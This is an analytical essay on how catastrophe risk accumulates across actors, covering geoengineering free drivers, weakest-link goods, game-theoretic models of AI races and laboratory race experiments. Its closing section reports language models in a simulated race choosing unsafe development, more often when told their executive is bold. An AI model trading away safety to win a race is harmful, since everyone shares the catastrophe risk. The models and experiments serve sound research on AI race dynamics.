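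Suppose one actor runs a 10% risk and 99 others run 0.1% each, for a total risk of 18.5%. The reckless actor contributes 0.105 to the sum, and the others together contribute almost as much, 0.099. Cutting the reckless actor's risk to 0.1% would lower the total risk to 9.5%, while cutting the other 99 actors' risks to zero would lower it to 10%. The reckless actor would account for more than 90% of the sum if there were only ten careful actors, but less than 10% if there were a thousand.

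The spread of risks between these extremes also matters. If each actor runs half the risk of the next-riskiest one above it, the riskiest accounts for about half of the total risk no matter how many more actors join. If the risks fall more slowly, from 10% to 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on down to 0.1% for the hundredth actor, the total risk is 41%, and stopping the riskiest actor would reduce it only to 34%.

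Taking a risk repeatedly has the same effect as having more actors take it. An actor that runs a 1% risk every year has about an even chance of causing a catastrophe within 69 years. Capping the risk of each project therefore does not limit the total risk unless something also limits the number of projects.

### Free drivers

Solar geoengineering, which cools the planet with particles, is the usual example of an actor imposing its own preference on everyone. Any of the twenty nations in the unilateralist's curse example could do it. *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman, 2015) cites a rough cost of eight billion dollars a year to offset the warming projected for this century. Almost any determined country with a medium-sized economy could pay that.

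Cutting greenhouse gas emissions is expensive, and a country that pays for it gets only a small part of the benefit. Each country therefore prefers to let others pay, which is called free riding, and the world gets too little of something that nearly everyone wants. Cooling the planet with particles, by contrast, is so cheap that the country that wants the most cooling can supply it alone, even if others want less. Weitzman calls this country the free driver. He also coined the word "gob" for something that is a public good to some people and a public bad to others.

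In his model, each country has an ideal amount of cooling, and its loss grows steadily as the actual amount moves away from it in either direction. Too much cooling hurts more than too little, because its side effects could be worse. The model assumes that the particles used for cooling cost nothing and that their effect is hard to reverse. If countries act independently, they therefore all get the highest amount of cooling that any of them wants.

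Suppose that five equally populous countries want the planet cooled by 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 2 degrees. A country loses 1 point for each degree too little and 3 points for each degree too much, the ratio Weitzman uses in his proposal. The best common choice is 0.2 degrees, with a combined loss of 3 points. With no cooling, the combined loss would be 3.2 points. The free driver cools the planet by 2 degrees and loses nothing, while the other four countries lose a total of 20.4 points. Weitzman proposes to solve the problem by requiring a supermajority vote for any increase in cooling.

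*Strategic dimensions of solar geoengineering* (Heyen and Tavoni, 2024) reviews a later model with two countries, in which free driving occurs only if the countries want very different temperatures or the particles are cheap enough. Otherwise each country leaves the work to the other, and there is too little cooling. Some models also include technology that can undo the cooling. This might deter the free driver, or the two sides might waste large sums working against each other. The review also covers a laboratory game in which players ended up near the highest level any of them wanted.

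The number of possible drivers is also uncertain. Andreoni, Chiani and colleagues, in *Identifying stable and effective solar geoengineering coalitions*, assume that only the United States, China, India and Brazil could develop and deploy the technology alone. If only four countries could act, rather than two hundred, the highest level of geoengineering that any of them prefers is likely to be less extreme.

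A principal with a risky project resembles the free driver in that it chooses a level of danger for everyone. But the free driver, a country that suffers from heat, wants the cooling itself, whereas a principal accepts the risk of catastrophe only for the gain. Even a very reckless principal would therefore be content with a safer way to get the same gain.

Risks also accumulate, so the 99 careful actors in the earlier example add their own risks to the 10% run by the reckless one. By contrast, once the most eager country has cooled the planet by 2 degrees, the others have no reason to add more particles. Too much cooling also does its damage gradually, which gives other countries time to object or retaliate, whereas a catastrophe cannot be corrected.

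The most eager actor doesn't always harm others. In *The Geoengineering Put* (2026), a vulnerable nation's credible threat to act alone triggers deployment, and deploying earlier would raise welfare in the model. The free driver would therefore benefit the world, but act too late. A risky AI project could also benefit others if its gains were widely shared. A project that doubled the wealth of all hundred principals would raise their expected total wealth for any *p* below 50%. How reckless a developer is therefore depends partly on how much of the gain goes to other people, and a developer may sincerely expect others to receive most of it.

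Heyen and Tavoni review a model by Bakalova and Belaia in which the other countries gain enough from restraint to pay the free drivers to hold back. Such a payment would also be well worth making in the hundred-principal example. If a project carries a 10% risk, the other 99 principals can together expect to lose 9.9 units, while a risk-neutral owner would give it up for 0.8, and even a risk-seeker with *a* = 2 would accept 0.9. But if all hundred principals can start such a project, they can all demand payment, which leaves nobody to pay them.

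### Weakest links

If each citizen of a low island builds the stretch of the surrounding dike that crosses their own land, the sea will come in at the lowest point, so the least careful citizen determines how safe everyone is. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, analysed public goods like this dike, where only the smallest contribution counts, and others where only the largest does. Economists had usually assumed that contributions to a public good add up.

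Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies these ideas to computer security. Each member of a group weighs the value it gets from a working system against the cost of its own effort. In a weakest-link system, effort above the lowest level in the group achieves nothing, so everyone matches the level preferred by the member with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost. A larger group is more likely to include a member with a very low ratio, so reliability falls as the group grows. When reliability depends on the sum of everyone's efforts instead, the member with the highest ratio does all the work and the rest free-ride. Reliability then tends to rise as the group grows.

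Hirshleifer found that the shortage of effort is milder in weakest-link problems, where only the smallest contribution counts, because nobody can shirk and rely on others to make up the difference. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, confirmed in laboratory experiments that free riding is lowest under this rule.

Catastrophe risk follows the weakest-link rule only when one actor's risk is much larger than all the others combined. If one actor has a 10% risk and 99 others have a 0.1% risk each, the weakest-link rule puts the total risk at 10%, but it is about 18.5% if the risks are independent.

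| Situation | If only the largest risk counted | If independent risks accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes | 10% | 18.5% |
| The reckless actor comes down to 0.1% | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| The other 99 come down to zero | 10% | 10% |
| The other 99 go up to 10% | 10% | over 99.99% |

A careful citizen on the island does no harm by letting a dike sink to the level of the lowest one, but when actors' risks are independent, copying the most reckless actor makes catastrophe almost certain.

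Carelessness can still spread from one actor to another. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) studies airlines that can pay to screen their own passengers' bags for bombs but can't screen bags transferred from other airlines. In its example with two airlines, an unscreened airline has a 10% chance of loading a bomb of its own, an explosion costs it 1,000, and screening costs 95. If the other airline screens its bags, screening saves 100 in expected losses and is worth buying. If the other airline doesn't, there is a 20% chance that a bomb will arrive from it anyway. The paper assumes that several explosions are no worse for an airline than one, so screening then saves only 80, and neither airline buys it.

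With many careless airlines, this effect can remove up to 63% of the value of screening. This is almost the same as the chance of catastrophe when a hundred principals each run a 1% risk, because both figures come from combining many small independent chances. On a computer network, where one infected machine can infect all the rest, Kunreuther and Heal found that the incentive to protect a single machine falls towards zero as the number of unprotected machines grows. A global catastrophe is closer to the network case than to the airline case, because one actor's failure can harm everyone, whereas a bomb destroys only one plane.

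Other people's risks can affect an owner's decision if the gain comes before any catastrophe. They made no difference to the decision to copy in the hundred-principal example, because a catastrophe would wipe out the owner's gain along with everything else. Suppose instead that a project with a 1% chance of catastrophe immediately gives its owner a benefit worth 0.005 units, which the owner keeps whatever happens later. A risk-neutral owner acting alone would refuse, since the expected loss is 0.01 units. Once 69 others have gone ahead with such projects, everything has slightly less than an even chance of surviving. The expected loss from one more project is then below 0.005 units, so the same owner accepts. A company that can pay out profits for years before any disaster might reason this way.

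The process can also run in reverse. Heal and Kunreuther (2002), in *You Only Die Once*, extend the model to airlines with unequal risks and ask which group of airlines could lead the rest to screen bags by screening first. When such a group exists, it consists of the airlines that impose the largest risks on others. In one example, screening costs 85 but is worth only about 71 to each of two airlines while a third, much more dangerous airline does not screen, so neither buys it. Once the third airline starts screening, the value to the other two rises to 90 and both buy it.

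Restraining the most reckless actor can therefore reduce the total risk by more than that actor's own contribution, if the others were careless only because that actor was. It would not have this effect on principals who copy a project to keep their shares, because each gains from copying it regardless of what the others do.

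## Models in which actors race

In the hundred-principal example, each principal gained from copying a dangerous project whatever the others did. A race adds a prize for finishing first, but a catastrophe would ruin the winner along with everyone else. Researchers who have modelled such races disagree about whether a large enough danger would therefore slow all the competitors down.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built the first of these models in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to create a powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so choosing a higher safety level makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team scores 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster,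 and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Competition can lead teams in this model to cut safety even though none of them enjoys risk. If nobody knows any team's capability, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or full safety if this value exceeds 1. Adding teams lowers *s* because a team's carelessness only matters to it if it wins, and it is less likely to win against more rivals. The table gives the chance of disaster for *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2.

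| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of rivals' progress makes the two-team race more dangerous, because a leader with a close rival has to cut safety to stay ahead. Adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability, because only the weaker teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. For *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

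### A catastrophe that cancels out

The teams in that model keep some precautions, because a team that wins carelessly may lose what it won. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, David Tan argues that the size of the catastrophe does nothing to restrain actors racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work.

Two risk-neutral states can each deploy an AGI worth *V*. Deployment costs *I* and is safe with probability *π*, which rises with the time spent on safety research. The state that deploys is the leader and the other is the follower, which gets a fraction *S* of the value. If the AGI is unsafe, both states lose *D*. Their expected payoffs are

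leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*.

The term (1 − *π*)*D* appears in both payoffs, so it drops out when a state compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*). But the leader expects a positive payoff only if *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/((1 − *S*)*π*). Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", where states deploy even though they expect a loss.

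Suppose the winner takes everything (*S* = 0), deployment is safe 80% of the time, deploying lowers the leader's payoff by 1, and a catastrophe lowers each state's payoff by 20. The suicide region then runs from *V* = 1.25 to *V* = 6.25. At *V* = 5 the leader expects −1 and the follower −4, so each state would rather be the leader. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, the lower threshold would stay at 1.25 and the upper one would rise to 51.25. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range of *V* in which states deploy at an expected loss.

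In a nuclear standoff, a side that holds its fire can expect to survive if the other side also refrains, so the more destructive a war would be, the less attractive a first strike is. Waiting doesn't protect the follower in Tan's model, because the leader's AGI could destroy it anyway.

If a state believes that its own AGI would be safer than its rival's, *D* no longer cancels and instead pushes the state towards deployment. Leading then has an extra benefit of *D*(*π*ₛₑₗf − *π*ᵣᵢᵥₐₗ), which Tan calls the saviour premium. With *D* = 20, a state that rates its own system 80% safe and its rival's 70% safe gains a premium of 2. This exceeds the deployment cost of 1, so the state would prefer to lead even if the AGI were worthless. Both states can hold this belief, although at least one must be wrong. A non-fatal accident that convinced them both that *D* was larger would then speed up the race.

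### Liability and prize-sharing

One of Tan's remedies is to make only the leader liable for an extra amount if its AGI is unsafe. In the example, a planner who counted both states' losses would deploy only if *V* exceeded 11.25. A racing state would wait for that threshold only if the extra liability were 2*D*, or 40. Tan calculates that this would eliminate the suicide region, while a smaller liability would only narrow it.

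Nobody could collect such a payment after an extinction. Tan therefore wants the state to deposit the money beforehand, through a catastrophe bond or an independent custodian. The state would lose the deposit if it deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong. This is stricter than his equation, in which the leader pays only if the AGI is unsafe. If the leader were certain to lose the deposit, it would need to be only 2(1 − *π*)*D*, which is 8 in the example.

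No one could pay even the smaller sum if *D* stood for the end of humanity. Tan accepts that full liability is impossible and expects the remedy to work best for disasters that people survive, though any deposit raises the threshold somewhat. The scheme also needs an authority that can make a powerful state pay, and inspectors who can tell whether an AGI is safe. A state that expects total dominance might pay the deposit and race anyway.

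Prize-sharing instead makes losing the race less costly. The follower's share has to be at least

*S*\* = (1 − *π*)*D* / (*I* + 2(1 − *π*)*D*),

which is 44% in the example and approaches half as *D* grows. At exactly half, neither state gains anything by being first. Tan suggests a windfall clause, a treaty that redistributes the profits from AGI. But he also assumes that the winner would dominate the loser militarily and economically, and in that case the loser could hardly enforce the treaty. The promise is more believable if winning brings less power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give one reason why it might: a state has a decisive advantage only while it controls its most powerful systems, and rapid AI progress makes losing control more likely.

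### What happens if both can wait

The comparison between leading and following leaves out the outcome in which neither state deploys. If that outcome is worth 0 to both, it is better than the leader's payoff of −1 at *V* = 5, so a state that was sure its rival would wait should wait too. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will deploy if the state doesn't deploy first.

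*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace. The first to develop AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both incur a shared cost *c*.

When the rival accelerates, *c* is already lost and a country should accelerate too, just as in Tan's model. When the rival keeps to the baseline, a country that accelerates gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) but loses *c*. With *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, the gain is 2. If *c* is 1, each country accelerates whatever the other does. If *c* is 3, both accelerating and both holding back are stable outcomes. Both countries do better if they hold back, but each has to trust the other to do the same.

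In a repeated version, AGI may take many rounds to arrive, and the countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. Restraint can then last even when *c* is small, provided that AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and the countries earn more when they all keep to the baseline than when they all sprint. Each country holds back because cheating would set off a sprint and it would lose those extra earnings. This incentive weakens as AGI gets closer.

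A forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), calculates that mutual waiting is stable only if the probability of catastrophe exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the harm from a catastrophe. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, this threshold is 10%. When deployment costs nothing and the winner takes everything, the threshold equals the upper edge of the suicide region. So the cases that Tan describes as suicidal are also the ones where two states could keep an agreement to wait without anyone enforcing it, if each could be sure the other would wait.

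One commenter objected that an ageing leader might see superintelligence as the difference between dying and living almost forever. That makes *W* much larger. If *W* equals *D*, waiting is stable only when the probability of catastrophe is above 50%.

### When pausing is a state's best choice

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, go further and find conditions under which a state should pause even if its rival races. Their two states each choose to pause, with safety *s* = 1, or to race, with *s* = 0.85. Racing improves a state's chance of winning. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − *W* (*W* here is the winner's advantage), and losing control of the AI costs both states *C*. State *i*'s expected payoff against state *j* is

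P(*i* wins) × [*sᵢ* − (1 − *sᵢ*)*C*] + P(*j* wins) × [*sⱼ*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *sⱼ*)*C*].

Only the winner's safety level affects the risk. A state that "pauses" can still win, and its AI is then certain to be safe, so pausing in this model is more like slow, perfectly careful development than a halt.

The table shows which values of *C* lead to each of the model's four possible outcomes when the winner takes everything and luck plays a small part (the lower of the paper's two main settings for luck). A leader that is "well ahead" would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice.

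| Outcome | What the states do | *C* if they are level | *C* if the leader is well ahead | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | below 1.6 | below 1.4 | 15% |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | 1.6 to 8.9 | does not occur | 0% or 15% |
| Subversion | Leader pauses, follower races | does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 | about 6% |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | above 8.9 | above 3.6 | 0% |

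In Subversion, the leader's caution gives the follower a better chance of winning. When *C* = 2 and the leader is well ahead, pausing while the follower races lowers the leader's chance of winning from 88% to 62%, but it also lowers the total risk of catastrophe from 15% to 5.7% and raises the leader's expected payoff from 0.45 to 0.51. The follower's payoff is 0.21 if it races and 0.12 if it pauses.

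The follower and the leader fear a catastrophe equally. The follower is less careful because it would probably lose a safe race, so it has less to gain from safety. Fear of falling behind also mattered in a laboratory race reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026).

Real states may also differ in how bad they think a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues give both states the same *C*, but each state's choice depends only on its own *C*, so their formulas also cover unequal values. In a close race, the more risk-tolerant state largely determines the risk to both. Suppose the states are level, and one puts *C* at 10 and the other at 1. The first always pauses and the second always races. The second then wins 82% of the time, and the total risk is 12%, not far below the 15% they would face if both raced.

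Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15% risk, based on surveys of AI researchers. They report that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, that between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, and that an older survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. None of these figures is 15%, so the choice of that number is a judgement. It also affects how much speed a state gains by racing, because the model ties speed to the safety given up. If racing carried a 5% risk, level states would need a *C* of only 5.2, instead of 8.9, to pause whatever the rival did, since racing would also give them a smaller advantage.

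The result depends heavily on the other settings too. Doubling the role of luck lowers the 8.9 to 2.2, and reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers it to 5.9. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' perception of *C* is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the creation of AI safety institutes. These show that the subject is getting more attention, but not how a head of government would weigh losing control of AI against losing to a rival.

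### Whether one actor's restraint lowers the total risk

The two models disagree because they make different assumptions about what happens when one state holds back. Let *p*₁ be the total probability of catastrophe if an actor races and *p*₀ the probability if it doesn't. If *G* is everything else it gains by racing, it should race when

*G* > (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *D*.

The size of *D* has no effect if *p*₁ and *p*₀ are equal. Tan makes them equal by assuming that a rival will build an equally dangerous AGI if the first state waits. Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that pauses may still win, and that its victory removes the danger. This makes *p*₀ lower than *p*₁, so a large enough *D* outweighs any gain from racing. A state that thinks it is safer than its rival believes that *p*₀ is higher than *p*₁, so a larger *D* makes it more eager to race.

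Tan's assumption fits two developers that are weeks away from releasing similar systems and are both unwilling to stop. If one withdrew, everyone would face the other's system instead. The assumption fits much less well when the rival is far behind or isn't really racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) contends that only Washington appears so far to be promoting the story of a race to superintelligence. If that is right, American restraint would reduce the total risk a good deal.

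The assumption that restraint helps is most plausible for a leader with time to spare, whose safe AI would then prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one. Roussel and colleagues admit that a loser might carry on and build its own AI. In that case, winning carefully doesn't end the danger, but each additional developer has a reason to stop because it would add to the danger. In the comments on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, its author notes that pausing can become the only stable outcome if a loser's AI can also cause a catastrophe.

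The threat of a shared catastrophe restrains an actor only to the extent that the actor's own choice affects whether it happens, and that effect may be too small to make restraint worthwhile. When a hundred actors each ran an independent 1% risk, one that held back gave up half its share but raised everyone's chance of survival by less than half a percentage point.

### Restraint that a rival can see

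Holding back can also reduce the total risk if it persuades the rival to hold back too. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered "I think so". Amodei agreed that this would be better, but said that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

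In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange and study two firms that each develop a technology until they choose to stop for good. Only the more advanced firm's progress creates risk, so one firm can't prevent the risk by stopping alone. But once one firm has stopped, the other compares the percentage gain in profit from further progress with the added chance of disaster, and at some point it prefers to stop too. If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, neither goes beyond that point.

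This result depends on how quickly firms learn that a rival has stopped and how much they trust each other to stop. If they learn too slowly, racing until disaster becomes a stable outcome. The same happens if each firm thinks it fairly likely that the other is the kind that never stops, and when trust is low enough, racing until disaster is the only stable outcome. Two firms that would both have stopped can therefore race to disaster because each suspects the other is reckless. When trust is moderate, faster detection can do harm, because each firm may wait to see the other stop first.

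In *Racing to the Precipice*, knowing more about rivals made the race more dangerous, but the effect depends on what actors learn. A leader has a reason to cut safety if it learns that a rival is close behind, and loses that reason if it learns that the rival has stopped. Monitoring may reveal either. Tan expects monitoring to calm a race while AGI is distant but to provoke a sprint near the end, when the laggard sees that it is about to lose.

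In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can pause and resume, and the danger depends on how far their technology is ahead of safety research. Of two simple patterns, racing and pacing, only racing is stable when the risk of disaster is low, both are stable when it is intermediate, and only pacing is stable when it is high. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

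A shared danger can restrain competitors, but it may have to be very large before it does. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives illustrative figures for three AI companies moving from automated programming to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. The companies take 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe if they race, but take 69 months and run a 4% risk under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of competition so that the companies would race at that speed. The figures therefore estimate what a common rule would achieve if the scenario were right, but aren't evidence for the scenario itself.

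If only one company adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only partly, and the risk falls by much less than under the common rule. If every company had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety research, with no limit on its speed, the risk would still be 54%.

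## Experiments with people and AI agents

The models of misjudgement, free driving and racing all rest on assumptions about how people behave when one decision can affect everyone. Researchers have tested some of these assumptions with volunteers playing for small sums, and more recently with AI agents. The results mostly support the worry that restraint breaks down easily. But in the experiments closest to an AI race, a company that gambles can ruin only itself.

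### People who want the same thing

*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments on the unilateralist's curse with 1,518 people, and three supplementary ones with another 847. In some, elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to imagined scenarios, and in others, members of the public played economic games.

People often imposed an event on the whole group when their own information made it look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. But they also disliked being solely responsible for an unexpectedly bad outcome, and this sometimes stopped them from imposing an event that looked desirable. The first tendency was usually stronger, so people imposed events too often. They did so less when only a few of them could impose an event and those few knew that the stakes were high.

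*Unilateralist*, a 2025 computer simulation by Baldava, reconstructs one of the games. A reward of a cent or a dollar is equally likely to be in box A or box B. The group opens A unless at least one player chooses B, in which case everyone gets B. Each player receives a hint that points to one box and has a stated chance of being right, between 51% and 100%. The players decide without seeing one another's hints.

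Insisting on B only when a hint for it is at least 76% reliable is less careful than it sounds. Suppose ten players all follow that rule, and one of them has a hint for B that is exactly 76% reliable. As with the scientists deciding whether to publish, her choice matters only if none of the others insists on B, and their silence is evidence against B. Given that evidence, the chance that B is right falls from 76% to about 4%.

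The table gives the threshold that would serve each group best if everyone used it, and compares it with 76%. The calculation assumes that hints of every strength are equally common.

| Number of players | Best common threshold | Group finds the reward using it | Group finds the reward using 76% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74% | 82% | 82% |
| 10 | 89% | 89% | 77% |
| 40 | 96% | 95% | 55% |

With a threshold of 76%, forty players would do little better than a coin toss, even though together they have far more information than three players.

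The participants seem to have made roughly this mistake. In Baldava's approximation of the data, the average threshold is about 76% for three players and a reward of one cent. Raising the reward to a dollar adds 4.4 percentage points, while raising the number of players to forty adds less than one point. These are a modeller's estimates and the exact values may be off, but they suggest that people were about as cautious as a group of three should be and hardly adjusted when the group grew. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* relies on actors making that adjustment.

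Individual differences make the problem worse. Thresholds in the simulation have a standard deviation of 13.5 points, so the boldest of ten players would typically act on a hint that is only about 55% reliable. The group's outcome then depends on that player, however careful the other nine are.

Risk tolerance can't explain bad decisions in this game. The only outcomes are the reward or nothing, so risk-seeking and cautious players should both want whatever gives the better chance of the reward. The game therefore isolates misjudgement, but we can learn little from it about people who know the odds and accept them.

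The dislike of sole responsibility is more encouraging, since it might restrain the heads of a few leading AI companies. But it helped only when few people could act, and AI may greatly increase the number who can. It also depends on people knowing that the stakes are high, and developers disagree about whether they are. Finally, a company that holds back may lose its market, a risk that policymakers don't face when they hold back in an imagined scenario.

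### People who want different things

In *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty* (2020), Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues tested Weitzman's idea of free driving in a laboratory. Players chose how much to contribute to a shared level of geoengineering, and some preferred a higher level than others. The total exceeded the level that was best for the group, so the group earned less.

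The experiment also let some players counteract one another's cooling. This led to heavy losses and very unequal earnings, because players who wanted more cooling and players who wanted less spent money undoing each other's efforts. Larger groups did even worse than pairs when counteraction was available.

This is a reason to be cautious about relying on retaliation to restrain a reckless actor. When the risk is a catastrophe, the nearest equivalent to counteraction would be sabotaging a dangerous project before it is finished, which could itself start a conflict.

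### A race between two companies

Fernández Domingos and Han put participants under competitive pressure by pairing them as rival companies developing a technology. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. In each round, both companies chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe development also earned a company 1.4 more points in that round, whatever its rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after each round from the fifth onwards it had a 20% chance of ending.

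The company ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and in a tie each company got 50. The winner could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything it had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the pair's group. A company that finished behind faced no setback, however many risks it had taken.

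Under these rules a small amount of risk is very profitable. The table shows how many points a company could expect to earn in a nine-round race, the average length the rules imply.

| What the two companies do | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once, against a rival that is always safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always unsafe, against a rival that is always safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
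| Both always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always safe, against a rival that is always unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A player who chooses unsafe development in just one round finishes half a step ahead of a rival that always plays safe. Even at the highest risk setting, that choice carries only a 10% chance of a setback, and it nearly doubles the prize. The rival then has an equally good reason to catch up. If both end up choosing unsafe development in every round, they earn about a ninth of what they would have earned by staying safe.

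Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting the data. They expected people to choose unsafe development less often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and each person's attitude to risk to predict how often they chose it. Neither prediction held up. From the second round onwards, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time at both risk levels.

The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing that people weren't behaving as their original model predicted. Unsafe choices were somewhat more common in that group, at 64%. (A caption in the paper reverses this, but the averages show it clearly.) People therefore responded only weakly to a very large difference in risk. At its main setting, the accompanying evolutionary model predicts unsafe play about 99%, 98% and 2% of the time at the three risk levels, which means the highest risk should deter almost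 everyone. The model fits the results better when it allows for a lot of noise in people's choices.

### Attitudes to risk

Each participant in the experiment first chose one of six gambles, as a measure of their attitude to risk. The safest paid 28 points for certain, and the riskiest paid either 2 or 70 points with equal probability. People who chose riskier gambles were no more likely to choose unsafe development afterwards.

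*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same data and found a correlation of −0.015, practically zero. Its team includes both researchers from the original experiment. Average unsafe play stayed between 49% and 62% across all six choices of gamble.

Risk tolerance seemed not to matter here, but this is only weak evidence against the idea that the most risk-tolerant actor determines everyone's risk. The experiment measured risk tolerance with a single choice between gambles worth at most £1.40, which is a rough measure and can't show who would accept a 10% chance of human extinction. The race also gave cautious people good reasons to choose unsafe development, as the table of earnings shows. The results better support the conclusion that competition can lead people with ordinary attitudes to risk to take a lot of it, so removing the few most reckless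 people from a race may not make it safe.

### The rival's last move, and falling behind

After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the 2,888 choices that 338 of the participants made from the second round onwards. They describe these analyses as exploratory. Patterns found by searching existing data are sometimes due to chance, so a new experiment is needed to confirm them.

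People's clearest tendency was to follow their rival. In one version of the analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one. In the model the researchers had registered beforehand, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. This may be because the registered model allows for some pairs being generally more reckless than others. If two bold players are paired, each one's unsafe choices will tend to follow the other's even if neither is reacting to the other.

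The evidence about falling behind is weaker, although the effect gave the paper its title. In the fullest analysis, players who were ahead were less likely to choose unsafe development after a round in which both companies had played safe, but this was barely significant (*p* = 0.048). The result was no longer significant when the researchers left out each player's first move. After a player's own unsafe move, the pattern was closer to the reverse. In a simpler analysis that averaged over these situations, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose unsafe development.

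If the effect is real, incentives could explain it without fear. A company that is behind gets no prize unless it catches up, and it risks a setback only if it does. Unsafe development also pays more in every round, so a company that is losing anyway has little reason to develop safely. The follower in the model by Roussel and colleagues is in much the same position, and it races because it would probably lose a safe race.

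Together, these patterns explain only a small part of what people did, and none establishes a cause. A player's position depends on both players' earlier choices, and people who keep choosing unsafe development will tend to be in front.

A more basic limit is that, under the rules, only the winner lost its earnings when it suffered a setback. Nobody had to decide whether to endanger someone else, so the results can't distinguish people who accept risk from people who don't care about others' losses. They also don't show what people would do if a rival's recklessness could ruin them too.

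To test this directly, experimenters could change the rules so that one company's setback wipes out both companies' earnings. Some players might become more careful because another person's money would also be at risk. Others might reason, as the states do in Tan's model, that playing safe is pointless if the rival will gamble anyway.

### AI agents told how bold to be

Pham and colleagues gave this game to language models and added versions with three to five companies. When told nothing about the company's character, the models behaved very differently from one another. Over the first five rounds of a two-player race, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 17% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose it 83% of the time. People chose it 56% of the time.

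In some races, the researchers added a description of the company's executive that gave them one of six levels of willingness to take risks, corresponding to the six gambles in the experiment with people. The description was only an instruction and did not change the payoffs or the chance of a setback.

GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development far more often when the executive was described as bold. In the races with three to five companies, it did so in 5.9% of the rounds it began in the lead when the executive was at one of the two most cautious levels, 19.7% when there was no description, and 63.2% at the two boldest levels. When it was in last place, the rate rose from 12.1% at the two most cautious levels to 50.2% at the two boldest.

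GPT-5-nano was the least responsive of the models the researchers tested at all six levels. The table gives results for five of these models, ordered by how much more often they chose unsafe development at the boldest level than at the most cautious.

| Model | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds, no description | Increase from the most cautious to the boldest executive |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 50.5 points |
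| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 61.3 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 62.8 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 81.6 points |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 98.2 points |
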